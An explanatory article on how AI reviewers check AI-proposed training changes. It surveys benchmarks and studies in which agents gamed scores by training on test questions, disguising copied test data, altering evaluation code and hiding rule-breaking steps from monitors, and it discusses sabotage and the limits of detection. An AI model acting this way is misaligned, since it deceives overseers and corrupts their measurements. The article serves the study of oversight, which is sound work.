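# Using trusted and untrusted AI reviewers to check an AI system's proposals for its own training

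## When an AI system proposes changes to its own training

A large language model gets its abilities and habits from training. Developers show it text, or set it tasks and reward good answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. People used to choose the text, tasks and rewards, but language models now do part of that work. They write training examples, sort data, pick settings and draft rules for how a model should behave, and developers use some of this material to train the same model or its successor. Models produce it faster than people can read it, so developers have other AI systems check it first. Researchers began studying how far to trust those checks fairly recently, and most of the evidence comes from related problems.

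A self-proposal is a change that a model suggests to its own or its successor's training data, training method or governing policy. The model that writes the proposal is the proposer, and the person or model that judges it before adoption is the reviewer. An AI reviewer is also called a monitor.

### What a model can propose

The simplest self-proposal is a batch of training examples, such as question-and-answer pairs, rewritten articles or worked solutions. A model can also propose a data filter, meaning a rule or classifier that decides which existing documents enter the training set. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called FineWeb-Edu. A Llama model rated documents for educational value, the developers trained a classifier on those ratings, and the classifier cut 1.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web text to 280 billion,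 which is still too much for anyone to read.

Other proposals change the training objective, the training settings, or the written policies and rubrics instead of the data. A change of objective alters what training rewards or penalises, for instance by adding a bonus for short answers. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, Claude agents that propose training methods, do similar work. Training settings include the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and the number of passes over the data. A policy describes how the model should behave, such as when it should refuse a request. A rubric is a marking scheme that a grader, often another model, uses to score answers during training. Changes to policies and rubrics are the shortest proposals but may have the widest effect, since changing one sentence in a rubric can shift the reward on every answer the grader marks.

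Yang and colleagues divide self-improvement into acquiring data, selecting data, optimising the model and refining answers at the time of use, with automated evaluation alongside these. Examples, filters, objectives and settings fit this scheme easily. A rubric fits under evaluation, if it fits at all, and a policy has no obvious place. Published experiments seem to concentrate on data and settings, where researchers can use a benchmark to check fairly quickly whether a change helped.

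It also matters which model the change is for. If a model proposes a change to itself, the altered model writes the next proposal, so one mistake can lead to others. If the change is for a successor, the proposer stays the same but shapes the model that will take over its work, which may include writing proposals. A model can also propose training for an unrelated model, which isn't strictly a self-proposal but requires the same skills.

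In most experiments so far, AI agents appear to train other models rather than themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical test, PostTrainBench. An agent receives a small base model (one that has learned from general text but has not been trained to follow instructions), a target benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours. It must raise the base model's score by choosing data and a training recipe. Gao and colleagues collected records of frontier models doing this kind of work and trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95, about level with GPT-5.5. The models it was improving were much smaller than itself, such as Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B. The experiment therefore provides decent evidence that agents can train a model they are given, but very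 little evidence about how a proposer behaves when the training would change its own weights.

### Self-Adapting Language Models

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes the material for its own next update and is then trained on it. The main test used SQuAD, a Stanford collection of short passages with questions about each. The aim was to store a passage's content in the model's weights, so that the model could later answer the questions without seeing the passage.

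The loop starts when the researchers prompt the model to list implications of a passage. This list is called a "self-edit". The system trains a copy of the model on the self-edit. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the self-edit's score. The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and each is used to train a separate copy. The self-edit that produces the most accurate copy gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The researchers then train the original model on its winning self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. They ran two rounds, with 50 passages in each.

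In symbols, with $C$ for the passage, $\tau$ for its questions, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $SE$ for the self-edit, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_{SE \sim LM_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\big[\,r(SE,\tau,\theta)\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward. The thing to notice is that the content of the self-edit enters this expression only by way of the score. Whether the statements in it are true, or whether it contains something nobody asked for, makes no difference unless the answers to $\tau$ change.

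The table below shows the percentage of SQuAD questions answered correctly with the passage withheld. The first column is for training on one passage at a time, and the second is for training on 200 passages in a single run.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own implications, before any reward | 39.7 | 41.0 |
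| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two rounds of reward | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Zweiger and colleagues' main result is a rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Of that gain, 6.2 points came from having the model write out implications, and 7.3 points came from rewarding the edits that worked. More strikingly, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write training data for itself that was at least as good as data from GPT-4.1, a far stronger system.

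In a second experiment, the self-edit was a choice of training settings. A small Llama model was given visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It chose how to make more examples from those provided (by rotating or flipping them, for instance), what learning rate to use, how many training passes to make, and whether to compute the training error over all tokens or only those of the answer. After the model was trained to write self-edits, 72.5% of them led to a correct solution, up from 20% before. The test was small, with eight puzzles and five self-edits for each, so 72.5% is 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew the model could solve under the right settings.

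SEAL has no reviewer, and a score determines which self-edits the model learns to repeat. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as new edits overwrote old learning. The reward didn't penalise this loss, which they found by going back and testing for it. They also point out that the method needs a ready-made set of questions for each passage, and suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is still in view. That would make the method much more widely usable, but the model would then be writing the questions used to score its own edits.

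In SEAL, people still wrote the instruction to list implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, January 2026) had the model write its own instructions. The model, Qwen3-8B, first wrote templates, each containing an instruction for what the training data should look like and a set of training settings, and then filled them in. Each round used five templates, with three completions per template for each of 50 passages, making 750 self-edits. In one version, the model also saw the two best and two worst templates from an archive of earlier attempts.

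Even with the extra freedom, the model has not yet matched the best template written by a person. Without the archive, it did about as well as SEAL's original "implications" instruction. With the archive, its accuracy peaked at 45.1%, against 50.3% for the best human-written template, which asked for the passage to be rewritten in a few different ways. (These figures aren't comparable with SEAL's 47.0%, because Cheong and colleagues used a newer model and left the original passage out of the training data.) The model's templates also became alike within a few rounds, and the archive, which helped at first, could speed up this convergence. A second AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the answers but had no control over the self-edits.

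### From a score to a review

A developer who wants someone to judge a change before it reaches the real model needs more steps than SEAL has. A full sequence looks like this:

1. The proposer submits the change itself, whether data, settings or text, with a reason for it.
2. An AI reviewer examines the submission.
3. The reviewer flags the proposal as suspect or approves it.
4. Human experts audit the flagged proposals in depth, and ideally a sample of the approved ones.
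5. Developers carry out a trial training run, in which they train a separate copy of the model on the change and test the copy.
6. If the copy passes, they adopt the change.

SEAL goes straight from the first step to the fifth. This was feasible for Zweiger and colleagues because training and testing a copy of their model took 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, though they list even that as a serious drawback. A trial run on a frontier model is far more expensive, which is the practical reason to read proposals before training on them.

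Two numbers measure a reviewer's performance at the third step. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good proposals it flags. Suppose 200 proposals arrive in a month and 10 of them are bad. If the reviewer flags 8 of the bad ones and 19 of the 190 good ones, its catch rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. The auditors then have 27 proposals to read, 19 of which are good, and the reviewer has approved two bad ones. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a reviewer that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

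The value of a flag also depends on how common bad proposals are. If only 2 of the 200 are bad, the same reviewer will still flag about 20 good proposals, along with one or two bad ones, so only about one flag in thirteen will point to a real problem. If the experts have time for ten audits a month, they may well miss it.

A trusted AI reviewer is a model, usually weaker than the proposer, that its operators have grounds to believe will not deliberately mislead them, though what counts as sufficient grounds is debatable. An untrusted reviewer is a model, often a copy of the proposer, that the operators do not assume is honest. Choosing between them is difficult because the model best able to understand a proposal may be the one the operators have least reason to trust.

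### How much AI research AI systems now lead

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents involved, and where the computing power goes. The first measurement uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic found no area of the work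 at AL5.

The 26% figure covers research and development tasks in general, and only some of those are proposals about what a model should train on. Anthropic derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

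In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reads transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to humans. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. These systems monitor what agents do and don't judge training proposals, but machines are likely to do almost all of the reading wherever AI output grows and the number of experts doesn't.

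METR, an outside organisation that measures AI capabilities, also investigated how much Anthropic's own systems speed up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. The range is wide, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress.

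OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the recommended practices include both AI review and human audit of training data, with AI agents cleaning up datasets and people also checking them by hand. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

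OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model advanced from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews cover a whole model and its safeguards. When an AI system proposes a change to its own training, reviewers have to judge much earlier, looking at one change among many before anyone has trained on it.

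## Honest error, score gaming and deliberate sabotage in training proposals

When a reviewer finds a flaw in a training proposal, the developers need to know what caused it. The proposer may have made an honest error, a mistake made while trying to do what the developers asked. It may have gamed the score (also called reward hacking), raising a measured score without achieving what the developers wanted the score to measure. Or it may have committed deliberate sabotage, writing the proposal to mislead the developers in pursuit of an aim they would reject.

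The right response to a bad proposal depends on its cause. Pointing out an honest error may be enough to fix it. If the proposer gamed the score, the developers need a better test, or one the proposer can't see, or it will probably happen again. Sabotage is much more serious because it casts doubt on everything else the model has written, including its earlier proposals and its reviews of other models' work. Developers therefore can't decide what to do from just a count of bad proposals, such as the 39 methods flagged when Anthropic reviewed training methods proposed by Claude.

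In practice, there is no sharp boundary between honest error and score gaming. Suppose a proposer tries fifty datasets and keeps the one with the highest score. If one of them accidentally contains test questions, the proposer will probably keep that one. It did nothing dishonest, but its selection method favoured the faulty dataset. A sensible rule is to call it gaming once the proposer recognises that the score overstates the result and submits the change anyway. Researchers who count reward hacking don't always use this rule, which affects how their counts should be interpreted.

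### One dataset with three possible explanations

Suppose a model proposes 5,000 worked maths problems for training its successor, and 200 of them also appear in the 500-question test that developers will use to judge the successor. Without the overlap, the successor would have answered 60% of the test correctly. If it now gets all 200 repeated questions and 60% of the rest right, it will score 380 out of 500, or 76%, and look 16 points better than it is.

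The proposer might have taken the problems from a public collection without realising that it included test questions. It might have noticed the overlap and kept it because the score went up. Or it might have used the overlap to hide a weakness in a successor, so that the developers would adopt a model they would otherwise have rejected. The dataset and the trained model are identical in all three cases, so a reviewer who sees only the data can tell that the proposal is bad but not why it was made.

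Other evidence can help:

| Evidence | Honest error | Score gaming | Deliberate sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the proposer's work | No sign that it noticed the overlap | It noticed the overlap and kept it for the score | It meant to mislead the developers for some further purpose |
| Next proposals, after someone points out the overlap | The problem stops | It may find another way to inflate the score | It may pursue the same aim by other means |
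| Proposals made when the test no longer counts | The overlap still turns up now and then | The overlap stops | Flaws continue wherever they serve the hidden aim |

None of this is conclusive for a single proposal, because the record may be incomplete and a saboteur has reason to make its work look like an honest mistake. Concealment doesn't prove sabotage, since a model that games a score also has a reason to hide it from whoever enforces the rules. Many proposals from the same model, made under different conditions, would be much more informative than any one of them.

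A fresh test is the easiest check. If the developers write 500 new questions of the same difficulty, the successor in the example should fall back to about 60%, which exposes the inflation whatever its cause. The result can be less clear if test questions leaked into the training data. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes an experiment that compared models with and without leaked test questions in their early training. After later training on example answers, the leak raised scores only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the leak also raised scores on similar benchmarks that had not leaked. A model's results on new questions may therefore be fairly good even though a leak contributed to its original score.

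### How bad research could pass without a saboteur

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that ordinary review can miss a proposer's mistakes even when the proposer isn't trying to deceive anyone. They examine a plan for AI agents to take over more and more of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. The paper defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so an agent that sometimes games a score can still count as non-scheming. The researchers set sabotage aside and ask whether the plan could still produce a confident but badly wrong estimate.

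They start from the premise that some research tasks, which they call "fuzzy", have no clear criteria for success, unlike "crisp" tasks such as proving a theorem. For example, developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to find out whether it would. They have to test something else, such as the model's honesty in an artificial setting, and then judge what the result implies about the real one. Reasonable experts may disagree about that.

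One reply is that a task can lack criteria and still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to specify how. They also accept that capabilities research is usually easier to measure than alignment research. This matters a lot here because many training proposals aim only to raise a benchmark score. But a developer also wants to know what else the change will do to the model, which no single benchmark can measure.

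The next premise is that human judgement on some fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't fix it. Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" despite a lack of evidence for it. In a more recent example, from OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three expert software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 coding problems, and the company used their reviews to select a benchmark of 500. It later audited 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The audit concentrated on suspicious cases, so the rate among the other 362 is unknown. The flawed problems got through review without anyone having to deceive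 the reviewers, even though software tests are about as crisp as criteria get.

But OpenAI did eventually find the flaws, and physicists did give up the aether. This seems to me the most serious objection to the premise. Although individuals judge badly, science corrects itself as people build on each other's work and discover what fails. Bowkis and colleagues respond that correction works well only where people can test ideas easily and survive being wrong. If a safety estimate is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices. I find that convincing for a decision to deploy a powerful system, but less so for most training proposals, where developers can train a copy, test it and throw it away. Even then, the trial helps only if somebody thinks to test for what went wrong.

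Bowkis and colleagues conclude that serious errors can pass undetected even when AI agents aren't scheming. Their main reason is that if human reviewers reward work that looks right to them, training discourages only the errors they notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. And agents produce work quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure to read faster.

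People can draw a wrong conclusion from correct results if they treat the results as independent when they aren't. Suppose they start with even odds that the next model is scheming, then read ten papers, each of which doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against scheming, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, leaving the chance near one in three.

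However, people currently catch many of these errors fairly easily, as Bowkis and colleagues concede. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures count only misbehaviour that somebody detected. Reviewers can also split a difficult judgement into smaller questions, which helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. How often that holds in alignment research is an open question. The argument therefore makes undetected error plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this by having an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and checking which errors reviewers find.

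### Gaming in PostTrainBench

There is much better evidence on score gaming, because researchers can give agents a score to raise and watch what they do. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ten-hour training test that Gao and colleagues later used for their Qwen agent. The test has 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover maths, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice. Agents get an H100 graphics processor and internet access but no starter code or training data. They may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a model they did not train from the base model.

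The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models score 7.5% before training, while the versions their developers trained to follow instructions score 51.1%. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own release.

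Even the gains that agents make within the rules overstate how much the models have learned. The base models score 18.1% without training when researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, which a little training can correct.

Some agents broke the rules. Rank and colleagues used another AI agent to inspect each run's code, and when the inspector detected cheating, they replaced the run's score with the base model's. In an extended evaluation, it flagged 23 runs by five agents for contamination, the use of test material in training. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these, out of its 84 runs. Some agents trained directly on test questions, while others passed them off as new examples or wrote training data to match particular questions the model had got wrong. One agent submitted somebody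 else's finished model. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent changed the evaluation software to inflate its score.

Rank and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any way of raising the score other than genuinely improving the model. Several of their cases look rather different once the question is what the agent knew:

- The tool-use benchmark has a portion labelled "train" that actually contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it repeatedly, affecting three of the four base models, and often failed to recognise what it was. That looks like honest error.
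- The same agent noted that it must not use OpenAI's service to generate training data, then did so more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see.
- Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that included problems derived from the coding test. The dataset alone doesn't reveal whether it knew.
- In another run, Opus 4.6 tried to disguise copied test questions. This is hard to explain as an oversight.

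The AI judge also had instructions to treat unclear cases of overlap as violations. That is a reasonable way to protect a leaderboard, but the 23 flags therefore can't be used as a count of intentional gaming. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may both miss violations and flag runs that had none.

They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the top-scoring agent had the most flags. I don't think their results support much of a trend, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

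### Optional shortcuts in BaitBench

PostTrainBench wasn't designed to measure how often agents game their scores, because its opportunities to cheat are unplanned and vary from task to task. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) included a deliberate shortcut in each task. Agents had to predict a number or a yes-or-no label from a table with 50 columns, and the shortcut would raise their score on a public test but fail on a hidden one. They could ignore the shortcut, and a large gap between the two scores suggested that they had used it.

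In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test. About 40% of the variation in the target depended on patterns that an honest model could learn, another 40% depended on which source a record came from, and the rest was noise. An agent that exploited the overlap could therefore explain roughly twice as much of the variation on the public test, but it gained nothing on the hidden test, where every source was new. A second task used near-duplicate records. In the third, the labels were assigned by coin flip, so an honest agent could do no better than 50%.

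Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. In half the runs, they added a validity rule that told the agents not to keep any gain that appeared to depend on leakage, duplication or overlap. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each submitted solution was reward hacking. The table shows the percentage of runs judged to be reward hacking, averaged across the two judges.

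| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The overall rate was 57.1%, and the rule reduced it by only 6.2 points. Most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's low rate is a little misleading because Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. In the others, its rate was 46.8%. The rate also varied widely by task, from 82.5% for shared sources and 72.5% for near-duplicates to 16.3% for coin flips.

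The 57.1% figure includes some honest error, because the judges' instructions counted "ordinary optimization" towards a flawed measure as reward hacking, even if the agent didn't know the measure was flawed. Also, in the runs without a validity rule, the instructions told agents to get the best score and put the test answers off limits, but didn't forbid using a record's source to make predictions, which a statistician might do if they expected more data from the same sources. The 54.0% rate under the rule is better evidence of gaming, because those agents had a clear warning about these shortcuts.

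Prasad and colleagues also examined what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges classed as reward hacking. In 42.7% of them, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In another 16.6%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. These two groups are the clearest cases of gaming in the study. In most of the remaining runs, the agent expressed only general worries about whether the result would hold up on new data, which is weaker evidence that it knew it was gaming the score.

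The judges seem reasonably consistent. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third AI judge from a different developer put the overall rate at 59.5%. Human checking was limited to 25 usable cases, most of them chosen for their difficulty. Each of the original judges matched the human verdict in 19 of the 25.

Clear rules may do more to prevent cheating in other settings than in BaitBench. In a small preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues removed PostTrainBench's explicit bans on particular kinds of cheating, and agents cheated in four of five runs. The researchers found no cheating in four runs with the bans in place. The runs differed in length and base model, so this result is only suggestive.

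### Why neither benchmark measures sabotage

Both studies show that capable agents often game a score without being prompted to cheat, and that some do so after a direct warning. This is a serious problem for anyone who adopts training proposals based on benchmark results. But the agents' only assigned goal was a high score, and the misconduct served that goal. Neither team gave agents a hidden aim or looked for signs that they already had one.

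These detection methods would also miss many kinds of sabotage. BaitBench's hidden test catches scores that don't hold up on new data, and PostTrainBench's judge looks for test material and forbidden models. A dataset that gave a successor an unwanted trait without changing its benchmark results could pass both checks, so the absence of confirmed sabotage in these studies is weak evidence that agents don't attempt it. A high rate of gaming isn't evidence of sabotage either. In many of the BaitBench runs, the agents openly described the shortcut they had used, which one wouldn't expect a saboteur to do.

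For future work, Rank and colleagues suggest instructing agents to pursue hidden objectives while training a model, then measuring how well the agents do this and how often reviewers notice. Like planted flaws, this would test reviewers against sabotage that was requested, but it would not show how often a model would attempt sabotage without being asked.

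## How Anthropic reviewed training methods proposed by Claude

PostTrainBench and BaitBench looked for cheating after the agents had finished. A developer would prefer to stop a bad proposal before training on it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to make other models safer. AI monitors checked each proposal before training, and another review looked for cheating after each run. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had published a related experiment in April on using weak models to supervise stronger ones.

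Most of the proposals were for training small open models from other developers, so they weren't self-proposals. A Claude model wrote training data for another Claude in only one smaller test. But a developer could apply the same review steps to a self-proposal, and few published studies describe such steps in this much detail.

### The agents' task

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves differently from what its developers intend. For each one, they picked a small model with plenty of room to improve. The last column of their table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed.

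| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67 |
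| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39 |
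| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26 |

On each benchmark, the share of the gap that a method closes is

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the model's score before this training. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares. If a method closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is only 32%. If it leaves any benchmark no better than before, the total is zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

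Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had written a survey of published methods, which the five agents used as a starting point. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, see the scores and try again. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on each other's code.

Chen and colleagues chose the task partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues' warning about fuzzy research tasks. In Chen and colleagues' setting, they write, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. "Objective" is a little strong, since people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. The researchers did check each benchmark by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. That should reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rarer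 one. If 5% of the examples had the wrong answer marked as correct, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time.

### Checks before training

Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper about its method, without results. The paper gave the reasons for the method, cited at least five earlier works, set out the training objective, data and settings, and declared any outside models the agent planned to use. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't adjust its explanation to suit the score. Medical researchers register clinical trial plans in advance for much the same reason. The agents also produced far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them, and the papers gave people something they could read instead.

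Chen and colleagues give an example that targets sycophancy. The agent would ask the model a question, add a stock objection such as "Are you sure?", and have the model write two replies, one that keeps its answer and one that gives in. Training would then make the first reply more likely relative to the second. A reader with some background can follow this idea fairly quickly. Later proposals were harder to follow because the methods became more complicated over the course of every run, according to Claude Sonnet 5's complexity ratings.

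A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, then read the code. It approved a method only if the method kept three rules:

- The training data must not pass on the abilities of the proposing agent or of any other frontier model.
- The method must not use benchmark or evaluation data in any form.
- No larger model may generate the data.

Without the first and third rules, an agent could raise the scores by having the small model imitate Claude, which would reveal little about whether the agent had found a good method. A second check compared the paper with the code. It rejected the proposal if the code did something materially different or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval applied only to that exact code, so the agent had to apply again after any edit. The evaluator scored only approved code.

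For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark that tested the same kind of behaviour on different material. The agents knew these benchmarks existed but never saw them. The researchers stored the data under a separate user account that the agents' processes had no permission to read, and the evaluator returned only overall scores. This protection is stronger than a rule because it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or a monitor's judgement.

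The code monitor was the same model as the proposer, which makes it an untrusted reviewer here. It might have the same blind spots as the proposer, or be lenient towards work like its own. The rules reduce this problem somewhat because some of them concern facts, such as whether a program loads a benchmark file, which a reviewer can check without much independence. Whether new training data imitates a benchmark too closely is more a matter of opinion.

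The monitors' job was also limited to checking whether a method followed the rules. The researchers used benchmarks to measure how well it worked, which was practical because a trial training run took half an hour. But a method could follow the rules, pass review and still achieve very little of what the researchers wanted. Chen and colleagues found this when they gave agents only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The agents hadn't been trying to improve two other benchmarks, and the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other.

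### The 39 flagged methods

After each run, AI reviewers read the full record of the agents' work on every method, including their written reasoning. The records were too long to read in one go, so Claude Sonnet 5 read them in pieces and gave each piece a suspicion score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 on any piece was enough to flag the method. An agent that considered a shortcut and then rejected it normally got a 3, but a concrete step towards cheating led to a flag even if the attempt failed. Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full to check whether the agent had cheated.

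Chen and colleagues report 39 confirmed cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. One of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the method they reported for a failure. (Their charts of the agents' progress add up to 1,660 methods, so the review may have left out 59. Including them would barely change the percentage unless cheating was much more common among them.)

The cases fall into three overlapping categories:

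- In 26 cases (67%), the agent submitted an unchanged model again, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score.
- In 10 cases (26%), it built training data that imitated a benchmark.
- In 8 cases (21%), it tried to hide a rule-breaking step from the reviewer.

These add up to 44 because some cases belong to more than one category. All three look like score gaming, since the agents seem to have been trying to get better results on their assigned tasks. Nothing in the published account suggests that any agent was trying to damage a model or pursue some other aim.

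Submitting the same model again is the mildest of the three, because it makes a score misleading without making the model worse. Honest agents can produce a similar effect by trying many methods, since the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually be somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. The eight attempts at concealment were only 0.5% of the methods, but they matter more here because the agents were trying to get a bad proposal past the reviewer. None of those eight methods reached the top three, nor did any that imitated a benchmark.

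The one flagged method that reached a top-three place was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The ten leaderboards have 30 top-three places in total. If flagged methods were no better or worse than the rest, chance would put an average of 0.7 of them in those places. One case is close to that average and too few to show whether cheating helped.

### Why the real rate of cheating is unknown

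The 2.4% figure is the rate of detected cheating. Calculating the real rate requires knowing what share of the cheating the reviewers caught, but the study has no independent record of which agents cheated. If all 39 cases are genuine and the reviewers caught 80% of attempts, there were about 49 attempts, or 3% of all methods. If they caught only a quarter, there were 156, or nearly 10%.

The two-stage review probably makes the count lower but more reliable. Opus 4.8 read in full only what the first stage had flagged, so at that stage it could dismiss false alarms but couldn't find anything Sonnet 5 had missed. This makes sense for avoiding false accusations against honest agents, but less sense for measuring how much cheating there was.

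Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning. This is decent evidence, but the argument is slightly circular, because people learn about cheating mainly from the cases they detect, and an attempt that left no trace in the reasoning would be among the hardest to detect. Anthropic also warns that future models' attempts may not show up in their reasoning.

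Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They think a model more intent on reward could interfere with the evaluation or report its results selectively. The 2.4% is therefore some evidence about Opus 4.8 in this setting, but very little evidence about how the same review would do against a proposer determined to deceive it.

The much higher rate in BaitBench also doesn't establish that these agents were far more honest than BaitBench's. Chen and colleagues had removed many of the obvious shortcuts by keeping the test data away from the agents. They also didn't count honest errors, whereas BaitBench's judges did. These two differences could explain much of the gap.

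### Safety gains and lost abilities

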